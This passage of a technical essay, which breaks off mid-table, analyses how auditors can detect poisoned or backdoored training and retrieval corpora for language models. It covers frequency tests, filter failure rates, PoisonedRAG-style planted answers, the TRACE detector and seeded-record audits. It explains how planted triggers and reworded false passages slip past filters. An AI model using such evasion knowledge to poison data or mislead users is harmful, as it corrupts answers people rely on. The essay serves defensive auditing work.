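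For a corpus with N string positions and a grid of d rows with w counters each, the probability that this estimate is too high by more than 2.718 × N ÷ w is at most 2.718^(−d). With a trillion positions, five rows of about 109 billion counters each would keep the error to 25 occurrences for more than 99% of strings. At four bytes per counter, the grid would need about 2.2 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of the machine that Xu and colleagues used to build their index. An auditor with less memory can use a smaller grid to shortlist strings, then count those exactly in a second pass.

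The expected count comes from the baseline. Suppose that a string's rate in an earlier, clean crawl implies 100 occurrences in the running example, and that the auditor finds 250. If occurrences are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The string is then

(250 − 100) ÷ √100 = 15

standard deviations above its expected count. The exact Poisson probability of a count that high is about 2 × 10^−36. With ten billion strings to test, the Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% threshold to 5 × 10^−12, and the result passes easily. Any count of 176 or more would pass.

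On these assumptions the test is powerful, particularly for a tag that rarely occurs in clean text, but it is much weaker for a trigger made of common words. If a phrase already occurs 10,000 times, 250 planted occurrences raise its count by only 2.5 standard deviations, and in ten billion tests tens of millions of clean strings would show an excess at least that large by chance.

The baseline also has to be large. If it is the same size as the corpus and contains the string 100 times, chance variation in the baseline reduces the difference from 15 standard deviations to about eight, which still passes. If it is a tenth of the size, the expected count of 100 is estimated from only ten occurrences. If the string were equally common in both collections and appeared 260 times in total, the baseline would contain ten or fewer of those occurrences about once in 1,100 tests, so ten billion tests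 could produce about nine million such results without any poison.

### Why clean strings fail the test

Words do not occur independently. A news story that mentions a boycott once will probably mention it again, and a boycott in the news leads to more stories about it. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, measured this effect in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. They compared words that had almost the same total count but differed in how closely they were tied to a topic.

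| Word | Occurrences | Stories expected under a Poisson model | Stories that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| somewhat | 1,013 | 1,007 | 979 |
| boycott | 1,009 | 1,003 | 676 |

"Somewhat" can appear in a story about anything, so it is spread almost as the Poisson model predicts. The uses of "boycott" are concentrated in about a third fewer stories than the model predicts, a pattern that held in each of the five years Church and Gale checked. Statisticians call this concentration burstiness. "Governors" was the most concentrated of the 53 words they compared, and the variance of its count per story was five times the Poisson value.

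They found that a better model lets a word's rate vary between documents. In the version they tested, most stories have no chance of containing "boycott", while a small fraction are relevant and use it at varying rates. They calculated that about 2.4% of the 1989 stories are relevant, with an average of 0.49 occurrences in each.

Burstiness within documents weakens the frequency test but does not make it useless. A variance five times the Poisson value reduces the 15 standard deviations to 6.7, just below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold. Changes in what people write about are a bigger problem because they alter a string's rate across the whole corpus. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that a string's true rate varies by 50% from one crawl to the next.

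| Model | Standard deviation | Distance of 250 from 100 | Clean strings expected to reach 250, out of ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 10 | 15 | Practically none |
| Five times the Poisson variance | 22 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Rate varies by 50% between crawls | 51 | 2.9 | 16 million |

(The last two rows use a normal distribution. Real counts have more extreme values, so these rows probably understate the number of clean strings.)

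New words are an extreme case because their expected count is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues mention several that spread with the arguments over AI, including "cogsucker", an insult for people attached to chatbots. In a crawl from before it caught on, such a word would be as rare as an attacker's tag, and a later rise to 250 occurrences would look the same as a planted one. A new product or a politician's name can cause the same kind of jump, as can a redesigned website that puts one new phrase on thousands of pages.

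Harmless strings often repeat many times in web corpora. In the Common Crawl text that *The Pile* analysed, the 1,000 most common 13-grams occurred between 20,000 and 11 million times each. The most common were rows of dashes and other decorative characters. An instruction to choose a forum, from standard forum software, occurred about 180,000 times. As a rough extrapolation, if the counts kept falling with rank at the same average rate as in the top 1,000, about 120,000 different 13-grams would occur at least 250 times. The number would be far higher for strings of one to five words. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that many of the most frequent strings of that length are web page boilerplate, such as "read more" and "view map".

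Searching for rare words does not help either. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found many words that occur only once in a corpus. What counts as rare also depends on the subject. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) notes that words associated with attacks, such as "bypass" and "injection", are rare in general text but common in writing about computer security. Checking a security collection against a general baseline would therefore produce many false flags.

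A more recent baseline reduces the number of new names, but it is also more likely to contain the poison. Church and Gale's results suggest how quickly a baseline ages. Across the 53 words, the correlation between a word's inverse document frequency in 1989 and in later years fell from 0.75 in 1990 to 0.67 in 1991 and 0.48 in 1992. An auditor could compare the corpus with several crawls of different ages and investigate only the strings that look unusual against all of them.

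Counting documents instead of occurrences removes the effect of repetition within a document. The ratio of occurrences to documents might also help separate triggers from topical words. A trigger that appears once in each poisoned document has a ratio of 1, while "boycott" has a ratio of about 1.5. But boilerplate also tends to have a ratio near 1, because it usually appears once per page.

### What the filters caught

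*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter on fine-tuning data. The filter flags examples containing words that appear unusually often in the suspect dataset compared with a reference dataset. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of a clean dataset called Dolly. They then tested it on examples with an inserted trigger word, and on data designed to make a model favour a particular person, country or religion without openly praising it. For the second kind of data, they also gave the filter an unrealistic advantage: the reference was a clean version of the same dataset.

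| What the filter examined | Reference dataset | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with an inserted trigger word | Ordinary instruction data | 100% |
| Clean version of the dataset | Ordinary instruction data | 3.6% |
| Poisoned data, four targets | Ordinary instruction data | 4.1% to 5.1% |
| Poisoned data, four targets | Clean version of the same dataset | 4.3% to 5.4% |

The filter caught the inserted word every time, but it flagged the subtler poison at nearly the same rate as clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence of that poison. Filtering with the ordinary reference did little to weaken the attack on GPT-4.1, one of the models tested. For three of the four targets, the model named the target as its favourite at least as often after filtering as after the removal of a random 10% of the data. For the fourth target, Stalin, the rate fell from 33% to 10%, but the same filter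 made no difference to the Stalin attack on a smaller version of the model.

These results do not show that 250 such examples could influence a model trained on a billion documents. Most of the poisoned datasets contained no clean examples, and the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. The experiment is better evidence about the filter, which compared tens of thousands of poisoned examples with clean ones and still found hardly any difference in their words.

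At a false-positive rate of 5%, at most one flag in 200,000 would be correct in the running example. Reviewing the 50 million flags at one minute each would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. A developer could instead delete everything flagged without review, losing 5% of the corpus. That may be acceptable, since the developers of Olmo 3 kept less than 4% of the web documents they started with. But deletion would help only against poison the filter can catch, and a trigger word stands out far more in a small fine-tuning set than when it occurs 250 times among a trillion tokens.

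More elaborate filters have also struggled with text that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag departures from it. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones about mathematics and set each detector to flag 2% of the data. Flagging 2% at random would have caught two of the 100 on average, but most configurations caught none. Poisoned examples were also about 78,000 times as common in this test as in the running example.

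### Can other patterns give the poison away?

There is still a good argument for inspecting the data. For a model to learn a backdoor, the planted documents must have something in common, even if it isn't a run of words. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker has to choose the poison first, so the defender can adapt the inspection to it. In their experiment, each poisoned document switches abruptly from ordinary prose to gibberish. A filter that measures how predictable text is might detect the change without comparing documents.

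*TraceGuard* (2026) reports the best result in favour of this approach. It describes a filter for multimodal data (text combined with another medium, such as images) that uses relationships among the examples in a corpus. Across 19 poisoned corpora, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples, and at least 90% in every corpus. Three other filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%.

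However, *TraceGuard* also flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents would have 54 million false flags and about 246 true ones. Deleting every flagged document would leave only about four planted ones, so the filter could be valuable for removing planted text, even though its flags would be useless as evidence that a corpus contains any. It is uncertain whether the filter would perform as well on plain text, or when only one document in four million is planted and the relationships it relies on are correspondingly weak.

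The base rate is less of an obstacle if the auditor reviews strings instead of documents, because a frequency test lists a trigger once, however many documents contain it. If the test produced 120,000 suspicious strings, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 2,000 hours, about one working year. The reviewer could open a few documents containing each string, and would easily recognise gibberish that always followed the same tag. A second automatic test could shorten the list, for example by keeping only strings that appear on unrelated websites and come just before a sharp change in how predictable the text is. None of these experiments shows that this combination works on a web corpus, but it would suit a rare trigger followed by a crude change in the text. It would do little to find posts that promote an opinion in varied, natural language, because they don't need a trigger or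 any unusual string in common.

An auditor who knows what a poisoned model does may still have no string to search for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a response that shares no n-gram with the poisoned text. But they inserted the poisoned samples, each 256 tokens long, more than once, so a search for repeated 50-token strings could have matched the copies with one another. The auditor would still have had to pick them out from all the harmless repeats.

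## Is detection easier in a retrieval corpus?

A model that searches a corpus before answering reads only a few documents for each question. Planted documents can change the answer only if they are among those few, so an auditor can check those instead of the whole corpus.

Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. An embedding model converts every document into a vector in advance, and converts each question into a vector when a user asks it. The system scores each document against the question, often by the dot product of their vectors, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths. It then gives the language model the question and the k highest-scoring documents, where k is typically five or ten.

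### Five documents among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed that a few short texts can control an answer. They took 100 questions from each of three question-answering datasets, chose a wrong answer to each question, and planted five short texts for it. Each text began with the question itself, which brought the text's vector close to the question's. GPT-4 wrote the rest, about 30 words asserting the wrong answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", one text described Tim Cook leaving Apple to take the job.

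The system returned five documents per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

| Corpus | Documents | Planted for each question | Planted share of returned documents | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1 in 536,000 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1 in 1.0 million | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 1 in 1.8 million | 89% | 91% |

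Corpus size hardly matters, because a planted text competes only with documents about the same subject. In a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items. Reaching this rate required both halves of the planted text, the question and the false claim. The question alone reached the model every time but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time, while the false claim alone succeeded 69% of the time.

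*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that earlier attacks were much less effective in systems that split documents into chunks and rank the results a second time, although an attack designed for such systems did better. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one planted text per question. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defense that retrieves ten documents instead of five and filters them before the model answers. With five planted passages per question, this defense kept the attack success rate between 0% and 8% in tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

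Searching for exact duplicates does not help. When Zou and colleagues removed texts with identical hashes, the attack's success rates did not change, because GPT-4 had written each text separately. The five planted texts do share the question, but harmless runs of that length recur throughout a large corpus. The shared question is more useful once a user asks it, because the system can then use it as a reference text and check which of the returned documents repeat it. However, a help page or forum thread may repeat a question legitimately, and an attacker who knows the embedding model can replace the question with other wording that scores just as well. That version of the attack also succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions items.

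### From rare documents to rare queries

Suppose a corpus of five million documents contains five planted ones, all aimed at one question, and the system returns ten documents per query. If a query on that question retrieves all five, prevalence rises from one in a million in the corpus to one in two among the returned documents. A check with perfect sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 50,000 clean documents in a full scan, and only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. Applied to the ten returned documents, the same check would have a precision of about 99%.

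Narrowing the search helps even more when documents are compared with each other. Ten documents make 45 pairs, and both documents are planted in ten of them. The whole corpus makes 12.5 trillion pairs, including the same ten.

This calculation assumes that the auditor knows which question the attacker chose. In practice the check has to run on every query, and nearly all queries are clean. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of them, a million clean queries produce 10,000 false alarms. If there were also 100 targeted queries and the check caught them all, only about 1% of the alarms would be true. The precision formula still applies, but prevalence is now the fraction of queries that an attacker has targeted.

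Many users ask the same questions, so a reviewer can settle repeated alarms together. Repetition doesn't help with misses, though. If the system returns the same documents each time a question is asked, a check that misses contamination once will probably miss it again.

The documents returned for one query also resemble each other more than randomly chosen documents do. They are about the same subject, and those that correctly answer a factual question should give the same answer. A check that looks for agreement will therefore have a higher false-positive rate on returned documents than on random ones, which offsets some of the benefit of higher prevalence.

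A check that runs only on retrieved documents leaves many documents untested. *SENTINELRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran every query supplied with several datasets and found that 87.2% of the ordinary documents in MS-MARCO, and 95.6% in HotpotQA, never appeared in the top five results. This matters less than in a training corpus, because a document that is never retrieved cannot affect an answer. But a targeted question may be rare and important, such as one about the dose of an unusual drug. If it makes up one query in 100,000, the system must receive about 300,000 queries before there is a 95% chance that anyone has asked it, and the check may get only one opportunity to catch the planted document before the answer does harm.

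### How TRACE compares the returned documents

TRACE, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for an answer that recurs across the returned documents. Repeated wording is only part of the test. TRACE also measures how strongly each token influences the language model, using the gradient, which shows how much a small change in the token's vector would alter the probability of a given output. It works as follows:

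1. In each returned document, find the five tokens with the most influence on the probability that the model writes "Yes, the answer is:". Leave out punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and join neighbouring tokens into phrases.
2. Keep each phrase that appears in at least a₁ of the documents.
3. For each phrase kept, measure influence again, this time on the probability that the model writes the phrase itself, and take the top three tokens in each document.
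4. Raise an alarm if a token from the phrase is among the top three in at least a₂ documents.

Step 2 is an overlap check with very short n-grams. In the example about OpenAI, "Tim Cook" would probably pass it. The other steps require access to the model's internal calculations, so an auditor with only the documents can't run them.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with six small open models on Zou and colleagues' three datasets and planted texts, with five documents retrieved per question. With thresholds of three documents for a₁ and two for a₂, sensitivity was above 90% for nearly all the models. With both thresholds at four, the false-positive rate was below 10%. At an intermediate setting of four for a₁ and three for a₂, three of the models averaged a sensitivity of 88.1% and a false-positive rate of 13.2%.

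At that rate, a million clean queries would raise 132,000 false alarms. If there were also 100 targeted queries, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be true. Chen and colleagues also warn about base rates, and recommend using TRACE as a first screen and investigating its alarms further rather than blocking automatically.

Many of the false alarms come from documents that agree on a correct answer. At the intermediate setting, TRACE identified the correct answer as the suspicious phrase in 39.7% of false alarms. Chen and colleagues also assembled 17 sets of clean documents in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Across three models, TRACE raised an alarm in 20 of the 51 tests on these sets. TRACE can show that several documents are pushing the model towards one answer, but someone still has to check whether that answer is true.

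Returning more documents makes the problem worse if the thresholds stay the same. The table gives averages for three models at the intermediate setting.

| Documents returned | Planted when attacked | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 58.3% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 99.4% | 84.8% | 50.0 |

The second row matches the earlier example, in which half of the ten returned documents were planted. TRACE catches almost every attack but also raises an alarm on most clean queries, because ten documents have many more chances to share a phrase by accident. Raising a₁ and a₂ for larger sets should reduce the false alarms, and Chen and colleagues advise calibrating both values for each number of documents.

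TRACE depends on repetition, so it loses sensitivity when an attacker plants fewer documents. In the next table, the system always returned five.

| Planted documents | Clean documents | Thresholds a₁ and a₂ | Queries that raised an alarm | Queries where TRACE identified the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 and 3 | 23.0% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 and 2 | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 and 3 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
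| 1 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 68.4% | 7.6% |

With one planted document and thresholds of four and three, TRACE raised an alarm on 10.0% of attacked queries, a lower rate than on clean queries. Lowering the thresholds raised the figure to 68.4%, but TRACE seldom identified the planted answer, so most of those alarms were probably accidental. Chen and colleagues argue that planting fewer documents also makes an attack less likely to change the answer. This is true of attacks that rely on several documents agreeing, but *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes an attack designed to work with a single text.

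A correct alarm can still be useful beyond the query that raised it. With the most sensitive thresholds and five planted documents, TRACE identified the planted answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70% on HotpotQA. The auditor can then search for that answer in the rest of the corpus, where the attacker may have planted the same claim for other questions.

### The subject of the corpus

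Whether a planted document looks unusual depends on the rest of the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* tested this on two corpora, one of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security and the other of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The planted documents contained instructions for attacks such as bypassing a login system.

One detector flagged documents with many rare words. Another used query logs to compare how often the system returned a document for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones:

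score = sensitive ÷ (sensitive + ordinary).

A score near 1 means the document appears almost only for sensitive queries, as an attacker would want. The table gives the best F1 for each detector.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average document | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Sensitive against ordinary queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

All three detectors did worse on the security forum, but the query-based detector's performance dropped the least. Its score depends on when a document appears, so ordinary security vocabulary does less to hide a planted document.

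The size of the gap for rare words is doubtful. *Semantic Chameleon* also reports that this detector caught two thirds of the planted documents on the security forum at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That rate means 68 false flags, and catching two documents out of three with 68 false flags already gives an F1 of 0.05, five times the supposed best. At the same false-positive rate it caught all the planted documents on Wikipedia, so the direction of the effect is the same but the difference is much smaller. These tests used few planted documents, and the paper itself calls them exploratory. (It also describes the 68 flags as alerts per day. They equal the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of documents, so they are the false flags from one scan of the corpus.)

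The choice of retrieval method can matter more than a detector. In 50 attacks on the security forum, a system that ranked documents by embeddings alone returned both of the attacker's paired documents 38% of the time. Adding a keyword score, which rewards documents for sharing words with the query, reduced this to 0%. But when the attacker optimised the documents for both scores, the system returned both in all 25 trials on a smaller sample. Keyword scoring would probably not stop Zou and colleagues' simplest texts either, since they contain the whole question.

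### When the owner plants the documents

An owner can use the same property of retrieval to recognise a stolen corpus. Kwok and colleagues inserted 50 documents they call sentinels, which match the style of the surrounding text but describe things that do not exist, such as a drug called "Xylophine-9". If a competitor's system can answer questions about the drug, its operator has probably copied the corpus.

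Someone sampling MS-MARCO at random would have to read about 514,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding even one of 50 sentinels. The owner knows which questions should retrieve the sentinels, and can put them to the suspect system. When that system held a complete copy of the corpus, four questions were enough to establish the theft more than 99% of the time.

When the owner asks about all 50 sentinels, five matching answers count as proof that the system has the corpus. Systems without the corpus gave a matching answer at most 1% of the time. Kwok and colleagues assumed 2% to be safe, and at that rate a system without the corpus has a 0.3% chance of giving five or more matching answers.

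A thief may copy only part of the corpus. The number of sentinels in a random part follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Kwok and colleagues replaced with a Poisson distribution. They concluded that the thief must copy 23% of the corpus for a 99% chance that at least five sentinels are included. They justify the replacement by the corpus being much larger than 50 documents, but a Poisson approximation also needs the copied fraction, ρ, to be small. For a large corpus, the hypergeometric probability is very close to the binomial one:

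P(at least 5) = 1 − Σ C(50, j) × ρ^j × (1 − ρ)^(50 − j), summed over j from 0 to 4.

Setting this to 99% gives a ρ of 21.5%, so the approximation made the method look slightly weaker than it is.

A more important assumption is that every copied sentinel produces a matching answer. On a complete copy of MS-MARCO, only 39 of the 50 did. If the other 11 never work, the thief must copy about 27% of the corpus before the owner has a 99% chance of getting the five matches needed. When Kwok and colleagues tested a copy of 20% of MS-MARCO, they got only four matches, although they had calculated a 97% chance of success. Allowing for the 11 failures lowers that chance to 91%. One failure on one dataset is weak evidence of this effect, and with only 10% copied the method still worked on three datasets out of four.

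The sentinels were hard to find for anyone who did not already know them. Kwok and colleagues tried four detectors that look for unusual documents, each set to flag 5% of the ordinary ones. The detectors found between 0% and 14% of the sentinels, compared with the 5% that flagging documents at random would have found.

### On entry, in a full scan or at query time

An operator can check documents when they enter the corpus, scan the whole corpus from time to time, or check what the system returns for each query.

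| When | What the check compares | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | Each new document with known poisons and earlier documents | Can block a document before any user sees its effect | Poison that nobody has identified yet |
| Full scan | Every document with a newly found poison | Covers documents that no query has reached | Reworded copies, and poison without a reference text |
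| At query time | The returned documents with the query and with each other | High prevalence when the query is a targeted one | Single planted texts, and questions nobody has asked |

Checking for known text takes little computing, whether the operator checks documents on entry or scans the whole corpus. At the speed of the decon run described earlier, a scan of five million documents takes under three minutes. At the rates in earlier sections, one to three false flags per million documents, it would raise at most about 15 false flags. TRACE would take about 44 days of computing for a million queries, at 3.8 seconds each, and raise 132,000 false alarms. It is worth using only for poison that the operator could not have searched for in advance.

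Entry checks have to run again whenever a document changes, since an attacker can edit a page that was clean when the system first indexed it. They can also miss the first of several related documents, because it has nothing to match until the second arrives.

A query-time check must also leave the language model some passages to read. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested such a check, using a small model that judges whether a passage is misleading without comparing its wording to other text. For each of 200 queries, they mixed ten real passages with 20 machine-written clickbait pages. The system ranked these 30 and gave the top ten to the language model.

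| Where the filter ran | Clickbait among the documents the model read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.8% | 28% |
| On the top ten, after ranking | 2.5% | 23% |
| On all 30 candidates, before ranking | 0.5% | 83% |

With no clickbait in the pool, the model answered 84% of questions correctly. Filtering only the top ten results removed nearly all the fake pages, but left an average of 0.8 documents per query, which gave the model too little information. Filtering before the ranking let real passages fill the empty places. An operator who deletes planted documents at query time should therefore retrieve replacements for them.

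Filtering more candidates takes more work at each query, but if a verdict depends only on the document itself, the operator can store and reuse it. Judging 30 candidates afresh for each of 295,000 queries takes about as many judgments as checking all 8.8 million MS-MARCO documents once. But agreement among returned documents depends on which documents appear together, so the operator has to test it for each new set.

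## How can an auditor measure what a check misses?

Reviewing the flagged records measures a check's precision but not its sensitivity, because the planted records it missed are not among the flags. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports an audit with this gap. The researchers compared 3,064 brain scans and found no exact duplicates. To look for near-duplicates, they used two rough similarity measures to shortlist 33,432 of about 4.69 million pairs, and found no close copies among the shortlisted pairs from different patients. The paper acknowledges that they did not measure how many near-duplicates the shortlist would have caught, so copies may remain among the pairs they never examined.

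To estimate a check's sensitivity, an auditor needs planted records identified independently of the check. The auditor can insert known records, search the unflagged documents for planted ones, or compare the check's findings with those of a second check.

### Seeded records

An auditor can insert harmless test documents, called seeded records, into the corpus before running the check. The share of seeded records that the check flags estimates its sensitivity. The auditor keeps a list of these records and deletes them from the corpus afterwards, which is essential if they contain real benchmark questions.

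Suppose that the check finds all n seeds. If its sensitivity is s and each seed is an independent test, this happens with probability s^n. To claim with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, the auditor needs a perfect result to have a probability of 5% or less when s is 0.95:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4.

The auditor therefore needs 59 seeds, and the check must find them all. Finding all of 29 seeds would support a claim of only 90%, and a claim of 99% requires 299 seeds.

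If the check misses some seeds, the lower limit is the sensitivity at which it would have only a 5% chance of finding at least as many seeds as it did.

| Seeds inserted | Seeds found | Share found | Lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 59 | 58 | 98% | 92% |
| 59 | 54 | 92% | 83% |
| 59 | 47 | 80% | 69% |
| 300 | 240 | 80% | 76% |

These are one-sided limits. If a check finds 54 of 59 seeds, the usual two-sided 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 81% to 97%. An auditor who expects the check to miss one seed and still wants to claim a detection rate of at least 95% should start with 93 seeds.

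The calculation doesn't hold if the seeds are too similar. If an auditor makes 59 seeds from six templates, and the check either finds or misses everything from a template, there are only six independent tests. Finding all 59 seeds then shows only that sensitivity is at least 61%, because 0.61^6 is about 0.05.

An auditor who reads only a sample of the corpus should plant the seeds in that sample. Scattering them through the whole corpus would require about 4,900 seeds to get 59 into a 1.2% sample.

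### Why verbatim seeds flatter a check

Sela's *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) tested methods that look for contamination in a model's outputs by inserting benchmark questions into small fine-tuning sets. To confirm that the insertion had worked, Sela also compared each question's 3-grams with the training data. This comparison perfectly separated the inserted questions from clean ones in all 27 conditions reported for the largest model.

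The 27 conditions combined three benchmarks, three fine-tuning methods and three numbers of copies (one, five or ten). The fine-tuning method does not change the training data, and extra copies of a question add no new n-grams, so the 27 perfect scores amount to three tests of the overlap check, one per benchmark. All three used verbatim copies, whose n-grams were certain to be in the data. Sela treats the result as confirmation that the questions were inserted, not as a practical way to detect contamination.

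Clean questions were also easy to recognise because the training sets held only 132 to 1,300 examples, so there was little text for a clean question to match. In the larger corpus of the running example, the formula for chance matches predicts that a typical 3-gram occurs about 2.9 million times, so most clean questions would appear to be in the corpus too.

Verbatim seeds accurately measure how often a check misses verbatim copies. To measure how often it misses other contamination, the auditor has to plant seeds that match that contamination in length, wording and position. The table compares easy and realistic seeds, using results from earlier sections.

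| Check | Easy seed | Found | Realistic seed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-token n-grams with a stride of 50 | 500-token passage | 100% | 37-token comment | 66% at most |
| Any shared run of 13 words | Exact 100-word passage | 100% | The same passage with 30% of its words changed | 24% |
| At least half of the document's 13-grams match | Comment as a page of its own | 100% | Comment inside a 1,000-word page | 0% |

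In their scan of 736,803 training texts, Oblakov and colleagues tested one realistic alteration by putting test messages back into the data, some intact and some with 20% cut off. The intact copies had 100% overlap, and the shortened ones had at least 70% in every test set. A 70% threshold would therefore have caught both kinds, but an 80% threshold could have missed some shortened copies. Overlap falls most for short messages, since a ten-word message has eight word 3-grams and cutting the last two words leaves six. The researchers add that the scan can't detect overlap that survives only in translation or under the disguises they list.

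Whoever sets the threshold should not see the seeds beforehand. If the auditor adjusts the match length until the check finds all 59, that result no longer supports the claim of 95%, and the auditor needs 59 new seeds to test the final settings. Leaving the seeds among the flags sent to the reviewer also helps, because a reviewer who dismisses true copies lowers the sensitivity of the whole audit.

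### Hubble, a corpus with known insertions

An auditor can also test a check on a corpus to which somebody else has added text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, released one while studying how well language models memorise text. They trained models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. (Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was in the larger corpus. The backdoor in the 250-document experiment showed no such dilution.)

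They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. About half of the texts were never inserted, so an auditor can use those to count false matches. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger corpus.

The copy counts would be wrong if the corpus already contained the same texts, so Wei and colleagues searched the corpus for them beforehand, using rules that depended on the length of the text.

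| Text to insert | What they searched for | What they did after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, usually very short | The whole text | Dropped the question |
| Other texts of 11 to 40 tokens | The whole text | Removed the matching document |
| Longer texts, of L tokens | Runs of L/2 tokens, starting every L/4 tokens | Removed the matching document |

The search excluded short questions because removing every document that contained one could have shrunk the corpus too much. It removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total, and manual inspection confirmed its high precision. The inspection covered only matched documents, so it does not estimate sensitivity.

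The rule for longer texts would miss many edited copies. A 200-token passage gives three search strings: tokens 1 to 100, 51 to 150 and 101 to 200. One changed token leaves at least one string intact, but two changed tokens break all three if they fall in different halves of the passage (probability 1/2) and at least one of them falls in the middle string (probability 3/4, given that they are in different halves). The search would therefore miss 3/8 of copies with two random substitutions, even if it removed a document for a single match. This does little harm in Hubble, where the researchers wanted to count verbatim copies.

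Hubble inserts texts at a range of copy counts, which can expose a fault that planting each text once would hide. A check with an occurrence ceiling of ten could find texts with one or four copies but would ignore those with 16 or more. In Hubble's approximate proportions, it would find 20 of every 28 inserted texts (71%) but only 50 of every 514 copies (10%). An auditor who planted each text only once would never reach the ceiling and could report 100% sensitivity for the same check.

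The corpus is less useful for testing whether a check finds short comments, because each insertion is a separate document between two others. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the inserted texts, and these paraphrases are closer to what an auditor needs to test for reworded copies.

### Labelling records below the threshold

Seeds show how a check performs on the kinds of contamination the auditor thought of. To learn how it performs on other kinds, the auditor can label a sample of the documents the check passed.

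The clearest example comes from medical imaging. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, looked for duplicates among about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and recorded whether each cell was above or below the median brightness, which gave a 4,096-bit code. They flagged two scans as duplicates if their codes differed by at most 100 bits. They then labelled 5,000 pairs by hand, each made up of a scan and the closest candidate the search had found for it.

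| Pairs | Labelled | Duplicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 989 | 99% |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 974 | 24% |

About a quarter of the sampled pairs that the check did not flag were also duplicates, though the check would have looked almost perfect from the flagged pairs alone. Many of the missed duplicates were different reconstructions of one scan, or images of the same patient at different stages of a contrast injection.

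The check found 989 of the 1,963 duplicates in the labelled sample, but its sensitivity is not simply the ratio of the two, 50%. The researchers labelled flagged and unflagged pairs at different rates, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size. If there are F flagged pairs and U unflagged ones, and the duplicates make up a share d of the first group and e of the second, then

sensitivity = Fd ÷ (Fd + Ue).

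The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on how far from the threshold the sample of unflagged pairs extends. Suppose, for illustration, that a check flags 50,000 pairs and leaves 500,000 unflagged. If 24% of all the unflagged pairs are duplicates, sensitivity is 29%. If 24% of the 50,000 unflagged pairs nearest the threshold are duplicates and none of the rest are, sensitivity is 80%. Kirchhoff and colleagues sampled unflagged pairs according to distance, so their 24% does not necessarily apply to all of them.

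Their other results set an upper limit on the standard check's sensitivity. They knew of 118,487 duplicate pairs, of which the standard check had found 56,051. They found the rest by adapting the method to particular datasets and by tracing overlaps by hand. The standard check's sensitivity was therefore at most about 47%, and lower if other duplicates remain undiscovered.

Random labelling worked because duplicates were common. In the running example, suppose a full scan finds 200 of the 250 planted documents, leaving 50 among a billion unflagged ones. If an auditor labels 4,000 unflagged documents at random, the chance of including any of those 50 is 0.02%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to label 58 million. Finding none in the 4,000 would be weak reassurance, since by the rule of three the corpus could still contain 750,000 planted documents.

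A better method is to divide the unflagged documents into strata by overlap score and label the largest share of documents in the highest-scoring strata. The counts below are invented. They assume a check with a threshold of 0.8 that has found 200 planted documents.

| Overlap score | Documents | Labelled | Planted among those labelled | Estimated planted |
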